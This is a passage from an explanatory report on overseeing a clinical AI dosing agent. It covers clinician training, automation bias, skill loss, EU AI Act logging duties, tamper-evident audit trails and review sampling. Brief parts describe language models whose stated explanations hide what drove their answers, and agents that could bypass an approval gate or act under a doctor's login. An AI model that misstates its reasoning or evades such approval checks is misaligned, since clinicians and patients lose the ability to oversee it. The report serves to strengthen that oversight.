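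The researchers recommend teaching clinical teams the system's limitations and its intended use, including which patients it is for. They suspect a short briefing would have prevented the colleague's influence, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the hospital should also brief the nurses and pharmacists who work with the doctor, even if those staff never approve a dose.

Clinicians also need to know how well the system has been tested. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. They had not been told whether the AI was validated or experimental, and the researchers think the physicians probably assumed it was validated and free of errors. Clinicians may assume the same when a hospital introduces new software without describing its errors.

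For the anticoagulant agent, the essential facts would fit on one page.

| What to know | The answer for this agent |
|---|---|
| Intended use | It proposes dose changes when an adult inpatient's kidney function changes. It doesn't judge whether the patient should take the drug at all. |
| Untested patients | The company didn't test it on patients who weigh less than 45 kg. |
| Typical errors | About 4% of its proposals are wrong, mostly because of old weights, mislabelled samples or dehydration that will soon pass. |
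| Confidence figure | "92%" refers to the kidney estimate. It isn't the chance that a lower dose is right for this patient. |
| What it can't see | Paper notes, fluids given in the ambulance, results filed under an unfamiliar code, and bleeding that the patient has mentioned only to a nurse. |
| Reporting and stopping | The doctor can reject a proposal and report it from the same screen. The duty pharmacist can suspend the agent throughout the hospital. |

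The confidence figure probably needs the most explanation. If the company has calibrated it well, about 92 of every 100 estimates marked "92%" are close to the truth. But the company may have calibrated it on test patients whose recorded weights were correct. For the woman whose recorded weight is two years old, the agent could show the same 92% beside a wrong dose.

### A training plan for the anticoagulant agent

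Before a doctor can approve the agent's proposals, she could complete a one-hour session:

1. **Briefing, 15 minutes.** A pharmacist goes through the page of facts and shows three real mistakes the agent made during testing.
2. **Dosing by hand, 10 minutes.** The doctor works out the dose for three invented patients without the agent. In one case, a plausible change in weight changes the answer.
3. **Practice with seeded errors, 30 minutes.** She reviews 12 proposals in a test copy of the record system, four of them wrong. One more patient needs a dose change that the agent hasn't proposed. After each case she learns the right answer and where in the chart she could have found it.
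4. **Reporting and stopping, 5 minutes.** She reports a faulty proposal and calls the duty pharmacist to ask for a suspension.

Every three months, the staff member spends ten minutes checking five more of the system's proposals, two of them wrong, and works out one dose by hand. After a major update, the hospital revises the page of facts about the system and repeats the practice with errors typical of the new version.

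For 30 doctors, this plan takes a total of 30 hours at the start and 20 hours a year afterwards. That is manageable for one agent. A hospital with twenty such systems couldn't train every doctor for an hour on each, so it would have to reserve the full session for systems that can cause serious harm.

The hospital should be careful about using the practice session as an exam, because most scores are weak evidence of one doctor's ability. A doctor who catches half of all errors has a 6% chance of catching all four in the session, and one who catches 90% has a 34% chance of missing at least one. Missing all four would still be a good reason for more training. Together, 30 doctors review 120 wrong proposals, enough for a useful estimate of the ward's catch rate.

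A third of the proposals in the practice session are wrong, compared with 4% of those the doctors see at work. The pharmacist should tell the doctors this, because otherwise they may leave the session far too suspicious of the agent.

### Trained physicians with and without a language model

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Researchers trained 60 licensed physicians in AI, including the abilities and limits of large language models, then randomly assigned them to work with or without a model. LUMS, the lead researcher's university in Lahore, identifies the model as GPT-4o. Both groups could use conventional resources and had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Fifty-eight physicians completed the trial.

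Participants with the model averaged 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case.

This is a large benefit, and the researchers conclude that it highlights the need for AI education. But every physician in the trial received the training, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the model. Physicians without the training might have gained just as much.

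Physicians in the American trial by Goh and colleagues had no course like the Pakistani one and gained almost nothing from GPT-4, but the two trials are too different to attribute the difference in benefit to training. They used different models and different physicians, and the Pakistani control group scored some 30 points lower, which left much more room for improvement. With the model's help, the Pakistani physicians scored about as well as the Americans did without it.

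The model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it. They therefore lost some of the benefit of its advice, either by rejecting correct suggestions or leaving them out of their answers.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, trained physicians did worse when some of the model's advice was wrong. The two results could both occur if physicians simply accept most of what a model suggests, since they would improve when it is right and get worse when it is wrong. Neither trial shows that a course taught physicians to tell good advice from bad, which is the skill an overseer needs.

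### Comparisons with untrained people

To measure how training affects oversight, researchers would have to give trained and untrained clinicians the same mix of right and wrong advice. Sánchez, whose search ran until August 2026, found no randomised trial that did this.

A small experiment comes closer to this comparison, though its task was artificial. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 198 people classified samples with an AI's help, and researchers warned some of them beforehand that it could make errors. Afterwards, 93% of the warned group said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. The researchers concluded that the warning made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

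The warning's benefit was limited. Among those who noticed errors, the warned group estimated that 24.4% of the recommendations were wrong and the unwarned group estimated 20.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. It is also easier to notice that a system makes mistakes than to spot a particular one. Still, a warning takes almost no effort, and the result supports giving staff one before they first use a system.

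*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* tested a course for general practitioners and internists. After the course, and with help from AI, the doctors scored higher on diagnosis, treatment planning and patient counselling. The researchers explain that they had no control group because doctors would have had little motivation to repeat long tests without getting a course in return. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of the AI.

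A waiting list would solve that problem. Half the doctors would take the course now and the other half after the second test, so everyone gets it. A hospital could do the same when it introduces the anticoagulant agent, with 18 doctors in each half, as in the comparison of the two screens.

The doctors in that study also came to see AI as more accurate and became more willing to use it. This could make them better or worse at overseeing it. A course that mainly teaches people how to get useful answers from AI may leave them less likely to doubt those answers.

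Clinical training may protect against automation bias more than training in AI does. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested for this bias in 20 residents who read invented breast-imaging cases. More advanced radiology training appeared to lower the odds of bias by about 91%, but with so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller, and the researchers want larger studies to confirm it.

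*Implementation of AI in oncology*, a systematic review, found that most projects gave users little or no formal instruction in using or interpreting the AI. One project gave trainee surgeons a one-minute video.

### Training can make doctors too suspicious

Training that helps doctors catch more wrong doses may also lead them to reject more correct ones. In the earlier example, 40 of the agent's 1,000 proposed doses are wrong. Before training, the doctors catch half of the wrong doses and reject 2% of the correct ones. After training, they might catch 70% of the wrong doses but reject 4% of the correct ones.

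| | Wrong doses that pass | Right doses rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| After training | 12 | 38 | 50 |

The training made things worse if all errors are equally harmful, but it lowered total harm by more than a quarter if giving a wrong dose does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. A hospital that measured only the catch rate would call the course a success in both cases. The practice session therefore includes eight correct proposals, and the pharmacist should discuss wrongly rejected doses as carefully as missed errors.

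### Loss of skill

A doctor who mostly approves doses gets little practice at calculating them and seldom sees a wrong one. At four proposals a week and an error rate of 4%, a wrong dose comes up on the ward about once every six weeks. If four doctors share the work, each sees about two a year, and the quarterly exercise would add eight.

The main evidence that skills decline is the 2025 Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. The four centres in the study had introduced software that marks possible polyps. The researchers wanted to know whether endoscopists who had become used to the software did worse without it, so they looked back at procedures done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

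Nineteen experienced endoscopists carried out the 1,443 procedures. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Sánchez treats the study as an early signal and raises several objections. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use the software, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts. Even if the software caused the decline, the endoscopists may have kept their skills but searched less carefully because they had grown used to help. That would be a problem of habit and perhaps easier to reverse.

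These objections are serious, but the result is more worrying because the endoscopists were experienced. Nobody would expect them to lose much ability in three months, so either something other than lost skill explains much of the decline, or habits change faster than most hospitals assume.

Sánchez's review found no second study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after they had used AI, but a single author selected its sources, so it could have missed one. For now, the evidence of skill loss comes from one specialty in one country, and nobody has shown such loss for drug dosing.

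The software may still be worth using even if doctors lose some skill. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also reviews, similar software raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If both results hold, patients benefit while the software is working but are worse off when it fails or is switched off.

Loss of skill weakens oversight even while the software is working, because checking a dose takes much the same knowledge as choosing one. Suppose the ward doctors' catch rate falls from 50% to 40% over two years and nothing else changes. They would then let through 24 wrong doses per 1,000 proposals instead of 20, with no visible change on the ward.

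Sánchez proposes that hospitals check how well clinicians perform without AI and track how often they disagree with it, though nobody has yet shown that these measures predict harm. The dose calculation that each doctor does by hand every three months would be a simple version of the first check. If the ward's answers get worse from year to year, the hospital could limit the agent to giving advice for a few weeks, so that doctors write the orders themselves again.

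Junior doctors may need more than that, because those who start work on a ward with the agent may never learn the skill that a consultant with ten years' experience of choosing anticoagulant doses only has to maintain. The hospital could have new doctors choose doses without the agent for their first months, with a pharmacist checking the doses. This would take time and probably lead to a few errors that the agent would have avoided, and nobody has tested how long the period should be.

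## Logging what the system did and who approved it

A year after approving a dose, a doctor probably won't remember the patient, and the agent may be running on a different model, so anyone who wants to know what happened will depend on the log. From August 2028, the AI Act will require AI medical devices to write logs automatically, but it doesn't specify what an entry about a drug order must contain. It also lets hospitals and companies delete entries after six months in some cases, which may be before anyone notices that a patient was harmed.

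### What an entry has to contain

A good entry lets a stranger reconstruct the action without asking anyone who was there. In the example of the two screens, the 78-year-old woman's recorded weight was two years old, and the weak screen hid its date. Suppose the doctor using that screen approved the lower dose. The log could hold this entry, with invented names, versions and times:

| Part of the entry | What the log records |
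|---|---|
| Patient and trigger | Patient 4471, ward 6, 12 September 2028. New kidney result at 07:50 |
| Agent and software | Dosing agent under its own account, software version 3.2, model version of 4 August 2028, hospital dosing rules version 11 |
| Data read | Age 78. Creatinine 1.2 mg/dl, sample taken today at 06:30. Weight 72 kg, entered 3 September 2026. Current order: 20 mg once a day |
| Proposal | 09:14. Kidney function 44, below the limit of 50. Lower the dose to 15 mg once a day |
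| Agent's stated reason | "Kidney function has fallen and the guideline recommends a lower dose." |
| Checks run | Patient still on the ward: passed. Drug still active: passed. Tablet strength exists: passed |
| Shown to the doctor | Screen layout 5: name, new dose, "kidney function 44", "AI confidence 92%", guideline link. "Approve" already selected |
| Decision | Dr Keller, ward doctor, under her own login. Opened 09:40:12, approved 09:40:16. No edits, link not opened |
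| Write to the record | 09:40:17. The gate cancelled the 20 mg order and entered the 15 mg order, naming the agent as author and Dr Keller as approver |
| Read-back | 09:40:18. The order in the record matches the one approved |

The patient goes home, and her family doctor keeps renewing the lower dose. In May 2029 she has a stroke. An investigator finds that a nurse weighed her at 86 kg two days after the approval, which would have given a kidney estimate of 52 and left her dose unchanged. The log entry shows that the agent calculated correctly from an old weight, that nothing checked how old the weight was, and that the approving doctor spent four seconds on a screen that did not show the problem.

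Without the row recording what the screen showed, Dr Keller would seem to have overlooked a date in plain view. Ordinary software logs may well lack this information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs mostly record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, and leave out how people exercised oversight and who was responsible for the final decision. If the company keeps its old layouts, an investigator can rebuild the screen from the layout number and the logged values, so the log doesn't need a picture of every screen.

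The log also needs entries for proposals that the doctor changed, rejected or postponed, and for orders that failed to reach the record. In Wu and colleagues' schema for ClinGuard, the decision record includes the options the agent considered, the reasons for rejecting them and any reversal of the action.

### The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when the system has become dangerous or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the hospital during use.

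The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). These include the identity of the people who verify a match. The Act doesn't expressly require the log of a drug order to name the approving doctor.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act doesn't specify a log of an agent's working session. It cites a more precise requirement in a voluntary standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. Under that standard, logs of security-critical actions should contain the approver's identity, the time, the action's details and the outcome.

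A company could therefore satisfy Article 12 with a log that does little to help anyone judge the oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty but still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. If the sample entry recorded only the patient, the inputs, the output and the time, nobody could tell from it whether Dr Keller had a fair chance to spot the error.

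Article 26(6) requires the hospital to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise (European Commission, online text). Article 19 places a matching duty on the provider for the logs it controls (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

Control of the log is often split between the hospital and the company that supplies the agent. If the agent runs on the company's servers, the company may hold the records of the proposal and the model version, while the hospital holds those of the approval and the final order. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same problem for agents in general, where no single log captures the complete decision. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns that systems routinely outlast their hosting contracts,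 so relying on the vendor's log alone is risky. A hospital should specify in the contract how it will get a copy of the company's records, in a form it can still read after changing suppliers.

### When six months is too short

A hospital that deletes its logs after six months would lose the 12 September 2028 entry in March 2029, two months before the stroke. The order for 15 mg would still be in the patient's record, but the record of the old weight used in the calculation, the checks and the screen layout might be gone.

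Six months is the minimum for keeping logs, and "appropriate to the purpose" arguably already requires longer for a drug like this one. Other rules set much longer periods. Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The German Civil Code requires doctors to keep patient records for ten years after treatment ends. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, injured people can generally claim for up to ten years, or up to 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

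National rules on patient records may not settle how long to keep an agent's log, because it may be unclear whether the log is part of the patient record. The final order surely is, but the rejected proposals and the list of checks might count as technical data that the hospital can delete. A sensible policy would be to keep every entry about a change of treatment for as long as the patient record, whatever its legal classification, and to delete routine entries such as appointment reminders sooner.

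Saving storage space is a weak reason to delete logs early. In a test by Wu and colleagues, 100,000 compact log entries took up 48 megabytes. At that rate, the ward with 150 proposals a day would produce about 27 megabytes a year. Even if full entries were a hundred times larger, ten years of them would take up about 27 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

The GDPR is a better reason for limits, because it allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it. A hospital can justify keeping a dosing entry to treat the patient or answer a legal claim, but it would struggle to justify keeping every search the agent made.

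### The two draft logging standards

The draft logging part of the European standards series on trustworthy AI, prEN 18229-1, would link how long logs are kept to the kind of harm. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026. The provider would have to consider whether any hazard it has identified could cause irreversible harm. If so, the logs would have to last until people can identify the harm and attribute it.

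For a drug that prevents strokes, this would probably rule out deleting the logs after six months. The provider would still have to choose how long to keep them, and the stroke risk from too low a dose has no obvious end date. The patient might also have had a stroke on the higher dose, so people could argue as much over "attribute" as over "identify".

The draft defines traceability more narrowly. For Article 12, it means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The agent in the example met both conditions, since it was the approved version and proposed a dose for an adult inpatient whose kidney function had changed. An authority could therefore confirm that the system was traceable in this sense without learning that the doctor couldn't see the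 date of the weight.

The draft's definition of an event also covers an expected change that doesn't happen. This matters for errors of omission, such as when the agent makes no proposal after a fall in kidney function. But an agent that fails to recognise a laboratory result can't log the failure. To find it, someone would have to compare the agent's log with the laboratory's list of results.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, describes the usual parts of a log entry: the time, source, event type, data and severity. Events that can trigger an entry include unusual inputs, user requests, gradual changes in the model's behaviour and human oversight. The draft also requires the documentation to explain how the system handles failures, such as full log memory. For the anticoagulant agent, the safest response would be to stop proposing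 doses until logging works again.

Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act. By 5 June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage. The distributor iTeh Standards lists planned publication dates in May and June 2027, more than a year before the logging duty applies to medical devices.

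### What health record systems already log

Hospitals have long kept audit logs, mainly to detect people who look at records without a good reason. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes logs that track who opened a record, when and from where, and what they did, including any edits. Lawyers use these logs in malpractice cases, for instance to find out whether a doctor saw an important note at once or hours later.

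The FHIR data standard has two kinds of record for this purpose. An AuditEvent describes an activity, such as reading a chart or changing an order, including when it happened, which people or software were involved and the outcome. A Provenance record describes who or what produced a particular piece of data, such as an order, and from which sources.

Both record types can name software as well as people. A Provenance record for the 15 mg order could list the agent as author, Dr Keller as verifier, and the creatinine and weight entries as sources. FHIR supplies only the format, so each hospital's software has to fill in the records. Neither type has a standard field for what the doctor saw on the screen, so the hospital would need to store that elsewhere and link to it.

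### When the agent uses the doctor's account

The names in these records are reliable only if the agent doesn't use Dr Keller's login. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log a request an agent makes on a user's behalf exactly as they log the user's own actions.

The paper's remedy is a delegation credential, a digital pass that identifies both the agent and the person who authorised it. The record system checks the pass before accepting a request and writes both names in its log. For the anticoagulant order, the pass should also be limited to this patient and this task, so the agent can't use Dr Keller's authority for anything else.

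*Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a survey of 250 leaders at US health organisations. For clinical workflows, 35% ran agents under delegated clinician identity, 46% used a mix of that and separate service accounts, and 16% used service accounts alone. Imprivata, which sells identity software, published the survey, and its report doesn't include the response rate or questionnaire. Delegated identity is acceptable if the log distinguishes the agent from the clinician, but the figures don't show whether these organisations' logs do so.

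Brinsa also describes a simpler failure at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. An AI note-taker joined an online meeting through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there. The invitation and the accounts worked normally, but the reason for the access no longer applied.

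*Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* (Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina, 2026) proposes that hospitals testing agents should log every access to a patient's record, with its purpose, the agent's identity and a responsible person or organisation. Such a log would help in cases like the one in Ontario, provided someone also withdraws the access when its purpose ends. It would also show when an agent only reads a record, which leaves no trace in the orders but can still breach the patient's privacy.

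### Forged, altered and missing entries

An agent's own logs shouldn't be the only record that its actions were approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The mail system recorded one delivery, but the separate system that grants permissions has no matching approval. The mismatch can be detected only because the agent writes neither record.

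A hospital can likewise match every changed anticoagulant order in the health record with an approval in the gate's log. An order without an approval suggests that the agent bypassed the gate or that the log lost an entry. The names in the log also need independent confirmation. In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) found that a log that relied on agents to identify themselves recorded forged messages as genuine, while one that checked their credentials did not.

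People may also have a motive to change entries after a patient is harmed. ClinGuard makes such changes easier to detect by storing in each entry a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous entry. If someone changes the date of the weight in the September entry, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took less than a second.

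The chain can't prevent all tampering. Someone with enough access could delete the most recent entries or replace the whole chain and its checking software. Wu and colleagues therefore also call for storage that can't be overwritten, a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff, and regular publication of the latest fingerprint to an outside party. These measures protect entries from later changes but don't correct errors already in them, such as a weight the agent misread.

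### Decision2Care

Most agents based on language models record their work as text, which is hard to test afterwards. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes an alternative called Decision2Care. At each step, a model chooses from a fixed list of options or answers a yes-or-no question, and gives a probability for every possible answer. Separate software applies fixed rules to those probabilities, such as ordering a particular blood test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 0.5.

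Decision2Care logs each question, the patient information available at that moment, all the probabilities and the rule it applied. In one case, a patient had abdominal pain soon after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the system still gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89. It gave a blood clot in the lungs a probability of 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can see from the log which result led the system to the right diagnosis.

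In a test on the records of 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases, Decision2Care reached the recorded diagnosis in 86.5% of cases. A language-model agent run on three different models reached 86.1%, 89.9% and 91.7%. Decision2Care was less accurate than the two best versions of the agent but faster than all three, taking a median of 2.2 seconds per case compared with more than 90.

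That speed makes it practical to remove a piece of evidence and run the case again. When the researchers removed two enzyme results from admissions for pancreatitis, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference. Measuring these effects gives much stronger evidence of what the system relied on than its own written explanation does.

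The log also helped explain errors. At a confidence threshold of 0.70, Decision2Care kept 269 cases and sent the rest to a clinician. Four of the 269 diagnoses were wrong, and in each one the system's confidence had jumped after a single imaging report. Without that report, the system reached the right diagnosis in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the system treated this wording as the diagnosis.

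Decision2Care can log its drug choices in the same way. For a patient with appendicitis and an antibiotic allergy, the record shows that an allergy check flagged the system's first two choices and passed the third. Decision2Care also checks doses against kidney function, so a similar log could work for the anticoagulant agent. A fixed list keeps the system from inventing a drug or test, but it can leave out the option the patient needs.

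The results are retrospective, and the researchers knew the recorded diagnosis when they traced the errors, which a doctor at a confirmation step would not. Nobody has yet tested whether clinicians catch more errors with these records or how long they take to read them. When the researchers replaced the decisive results with normal ones, the system kept only 4.2% of cases, but it was confidently wrong in about one in six of them.

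### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

The sample entry includes the agent's stated reason, that kidney function had fallen and the guideline recommended a lower dose. Both parts are plausible, but the stated reason omits the weight, which determined the result. An investigator who read only that reason would probably look for the error in the blood test.

A language model's explanation of its answer can also leave out what influenced it. Bao and colleagues cite *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. In one of its experiments, the sample questions given to the models always had "A" as the right answer. The models chose "A" more often as a result, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. Those models are old, but the experiment shows why a fluent explanation isn't proof of how a model reached its answer.

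The log should still keep the agent's stated reason, because it may have influenced the doctor. The entry should record it as part of the agent's output, next to the data the agent read. To find out what caused the proposal, the investigator can change one input and run the agent again. If the recorded weight of 72 kg caused the proposal to lower the dose, the proposal should disappear when the weight is changed to 86 kg.

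The decision can be repeated only if the company has kept the model version of 4 August 2028 and the hospital has kept the exact inputs. Wu and colleagues' schema includes a fingerprint of the software build that checked the proposal, but a fingerprint can only confirm that a copy is the right one, so it doesn't help if the company has deleted the model. Some models also give different answers to the same input, so one repeat may not be enough.

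### Privacy of patients and staff

A log detailed enough for this kind of test is close to a second copy of the patient's record. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* proposes storing the patient data in the log only as hashes. An investigator can then confirm that the patient's weight in the record is the one the agent used, but if someone has since overwritten the record, the investigator can't recover the old value from the hash.

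Plain hashes are weak protection for data with few possible values, such as a patient's weight. A scale that measures in steps of 100 grams can give only about 1,700 different readings between 30 and 200 kg. Anyone who obtained the log could hash all of them and look for a match, unless the hospital had mixed a secret value into each hash.

It would be better for the anticoagulant agent to log a link to the exact version of each weight and blood result, and for the record system to keep old versions. The values would then stay under the record system's access controls. Staff who maintain the software could see that a check failed without seeing whose dose it was, while an investigator with permission could open the full case.

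The log also holds data about the staff. Dr Keller's four seconds may help explain one error, but a manager could use the same timings to rank doctors by speed. Under Article 26(7), employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system to which the workers will be subject, though it is debatable whether that covers a doctor who oversees one. Either way, the hospital should tell doctors what it records and who can see it. Doctors who think the timings will count against them can leave the screen open for a minute before clicking, making a quick approval look like a careful review in the log.

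## Reviewing logged actions after the fact

A log provides oversight when someone who didn't approve the actions judges a selection of them against a standard and has the power to make changes. Such a review is good at finding recurring errors, but ruling out rare ones takes thousands of cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that audit after the fact may be enough for administrative tasks, though not for treatment.

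Suppose the hospital runs the anticoagulant agent on ten wards and it makes four proposals a week on each, or 2,080 a year. If 4% are wrong and the doctors catch half of those, about 42 wrong doses a year reach patients.

### Who reviews, and against what standard

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where a department reviews bad outcomes case by case, without blame, and decides what to change. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to errors and near-misses involving clinical AI. They propose a standing group that includes clinicians, informatics and patient safety staff, and a pharmacist where needed. The group should be independent of the people who develop the AI or manage the vendor, report to the hospital's safety committee, and have authority to assign corrective actions.

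The clinician who reports a case supplies only what she can know: what the tool proposed, what a safe output would have been, what she did, and what harm resulted or could have resulted. Investigators then add the model version, the logs and where the data came from. If the logs are missing, the review still goes ahead, and the group can treat their absence as a fault to fix.

A pharmacist from another ward, rather than a whole committee, could read most cases in a routine sample, at perhaps ten minutes each, and pass on the ones she thinks are wrong.

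The reviewer needs a written standard, partly because people judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly. In the logged case from September 2028, Dr Keller approved a lower dose based on a two-year-old weight, and the patient later had a stroke. The reviewer should judge the approval on what the chart contained at 09:40 that day. The weight of 86 kg that a nurse recorded two days later can't count against the doctor, but the age of the old weight can, if the hospital's standard rules out basing a dose on a weight that old. The reviewer should also ask whether the doctor had a fair chance to notice the weight's age on the screen. Hiding the outcome from the first reviewer would help with both questions.

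Reviewers will disagree, especially about harm. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, had ten people with clinical backgrounds rate the same 50 AI errors. Their agreement on whether an error could cause moderate or severe harm was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For their main audit, Chen and colleagues had three people score each decision separately and used the middle score. A senior physician settled the case if the harm scores differed by at least two steps on a four-step scale, or if a rater disputed a critical treatment. The senior physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the remaining decisions to check that this rule was selecting the right cases for them. A hospital could run a smaller version in which two pharmacists score each decision and a haematologist settles disagreements. It should record those disagreements, because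 a dose that two pharmacists disagree about is weak evidence that the ward doctor was careless.

### Random, weighted and triggered samples

A random sample is the simplest way to estimate how often the agent is wrong, because every proposal has the same chance of selection, but the pharmacist will spend most of her time reading correct proposals.

A weighted sample draws more heavily on risky cases. It can still give a fair estimate of the overall rate if the hospital knows each case's chance of selection and corrects for it. Suppose the pharmacist reviews 200 of the year's proposals, half of them from the small group in which the recorded weight was more than a month old:

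| Group | Proposals in the year | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight more than a month old | 200 | 100 | 15 | 30 |
| All others | 1,880 | 100 | 2 | 38 |

She finds 17 errors, whereas a simple random sample of 200 would probably have included six or seven. Her raw rate of 17 out of 200, or 8.5%, badly overstates the agent's error rate. The corrected estimate is 68 out of 2,080, or 3.3%. The table also shows that most of the errors are in the low-risk group, so a hospital that reviewed only old weights would never see them.

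The third approach starts from an event, such as a dose order reversed within a day, a bleed in a patient on the drug, or a proposal a doctor rejected. Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of the national virtual care service Healthdirect Australia, told the news site Pulse+IT that a feedback loop based on clinicians' overrides was among the service's most valuable controls on AI triage.

Reviews of this kind probably find the most errors per hour, but they can't give an error rate, and they depend on somebody noticing something wrong. Mui and colleagues expect near-misses to reach review more often when clinicians recognise that AI played a part. Nobody rejected or reversed the dose in Dr Keller's case, so those triggers would have missed it for eight months. A better trigger would be a new weight, recorded within a week of a dose change, that differs from the old one by more than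 10%. The nurse's reading of 86 kg, against 72 kg in the record, would have sent the case to the pharmacist after two days.

The hospital needs triggers to find errors quickly and a random or weighted sample to learn how common errors are. It should also review the records of some patients whose kidney function fell but for whom the agent proposed nothing.

### What 300 clean cases can show

Suppose the pharmacist reviews *n* randomly chosen cases and finds no severe error. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

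*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

For small rates, this works out at approximately:

*p = 3 ÷ n*

Finding no severe errors in 300 reviewed cases rules out severe error rates above about 1%. With 2,080 proposals a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean about 20 severe errors annually.

| Clean cases reviewed | Rates above this are ruled out | Time for one ward to produce the cases | Time for ten wards |
|---|---|---|---|
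| 30 | 10% | 2 months | 1 week |
| 300 | 1% | 17 months | 2 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 14 years | 17 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 144 years | 14 years |

If one proposal in 1,000 leads to a dose that could kill the patient, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including such a case, so about three audits in four would find none. Reviewing 3,000 cases at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. If the pharmacist finds one severe error in 300 cases rather than none, the upper limit on the estimated rate of severe errors rises only from 1% to about 1.6%, a small increase for such an alarming finding.

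The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every severe error. If she recognises only half, every limit in the table doubles, so 300 clean cases rule out only rates above 2%. The rule further assumes that the cases all come from the same system. Evidence from before a major update or a change of laboratory units may no longer apply, and an audit of the previous quarter cannot detect a change made since then.

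### Signs that nobody checked

The log can also suggest whether doctors are reading what they approve, though each sign can mislead.

The length of a review doesn't reliably show how careful it was. Dr Keller may have approved a dose in four seconds because she had settled it with the pharmacist on the ward round an hour earlier, and a long review may only mean that the screen stayed open while she answered the phone. Whether she opened the chart in the hour before, and whether she slows down for difficult cases, are more informative. A doctor who spends four seconds on routine changes and a minute on those with an orange warning is probably reading the warnings.

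A good agent should produce near-total acceptance, even though that looks suspicious. If 4% of its proposals are wrong, a perfect doctor accepts 96.0%. The doctors in the earlier example, who miss half of the wrong doses and reject 2% of the right ones, accept 96.1%, so no audit of acceptance rates could distinguish them from a perfect doctor. Even 100% acceptance proves little about one person. A doctor who sees 50 proposals a year has a 13% chance of seeing no wrong ones, in which case accepting all 50 is correct.

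Missed seeded errors are the most direct sign, because the hospital knows the right answer. But each doctor sees only a few seeded errors, under conditions unlike those on the ward, so the evidence is more convincing when several doctors miss the same easy one.

A hospital could combine these signs with a second review of live cases, in which a pharmacist sees the chart as it was when the doctor decided, but not the decision itself, and chooses a dose. If the pharmacist's answers are right, comparing them with the doctors' decisions would give a catch rate and a wrongful-change rate from everyday work. But the sample would again contain too few wrong proposals to measure the catch rate precisely. Among 200 random proposals, about eight would be wrong, and if the doctors had caught four of them, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

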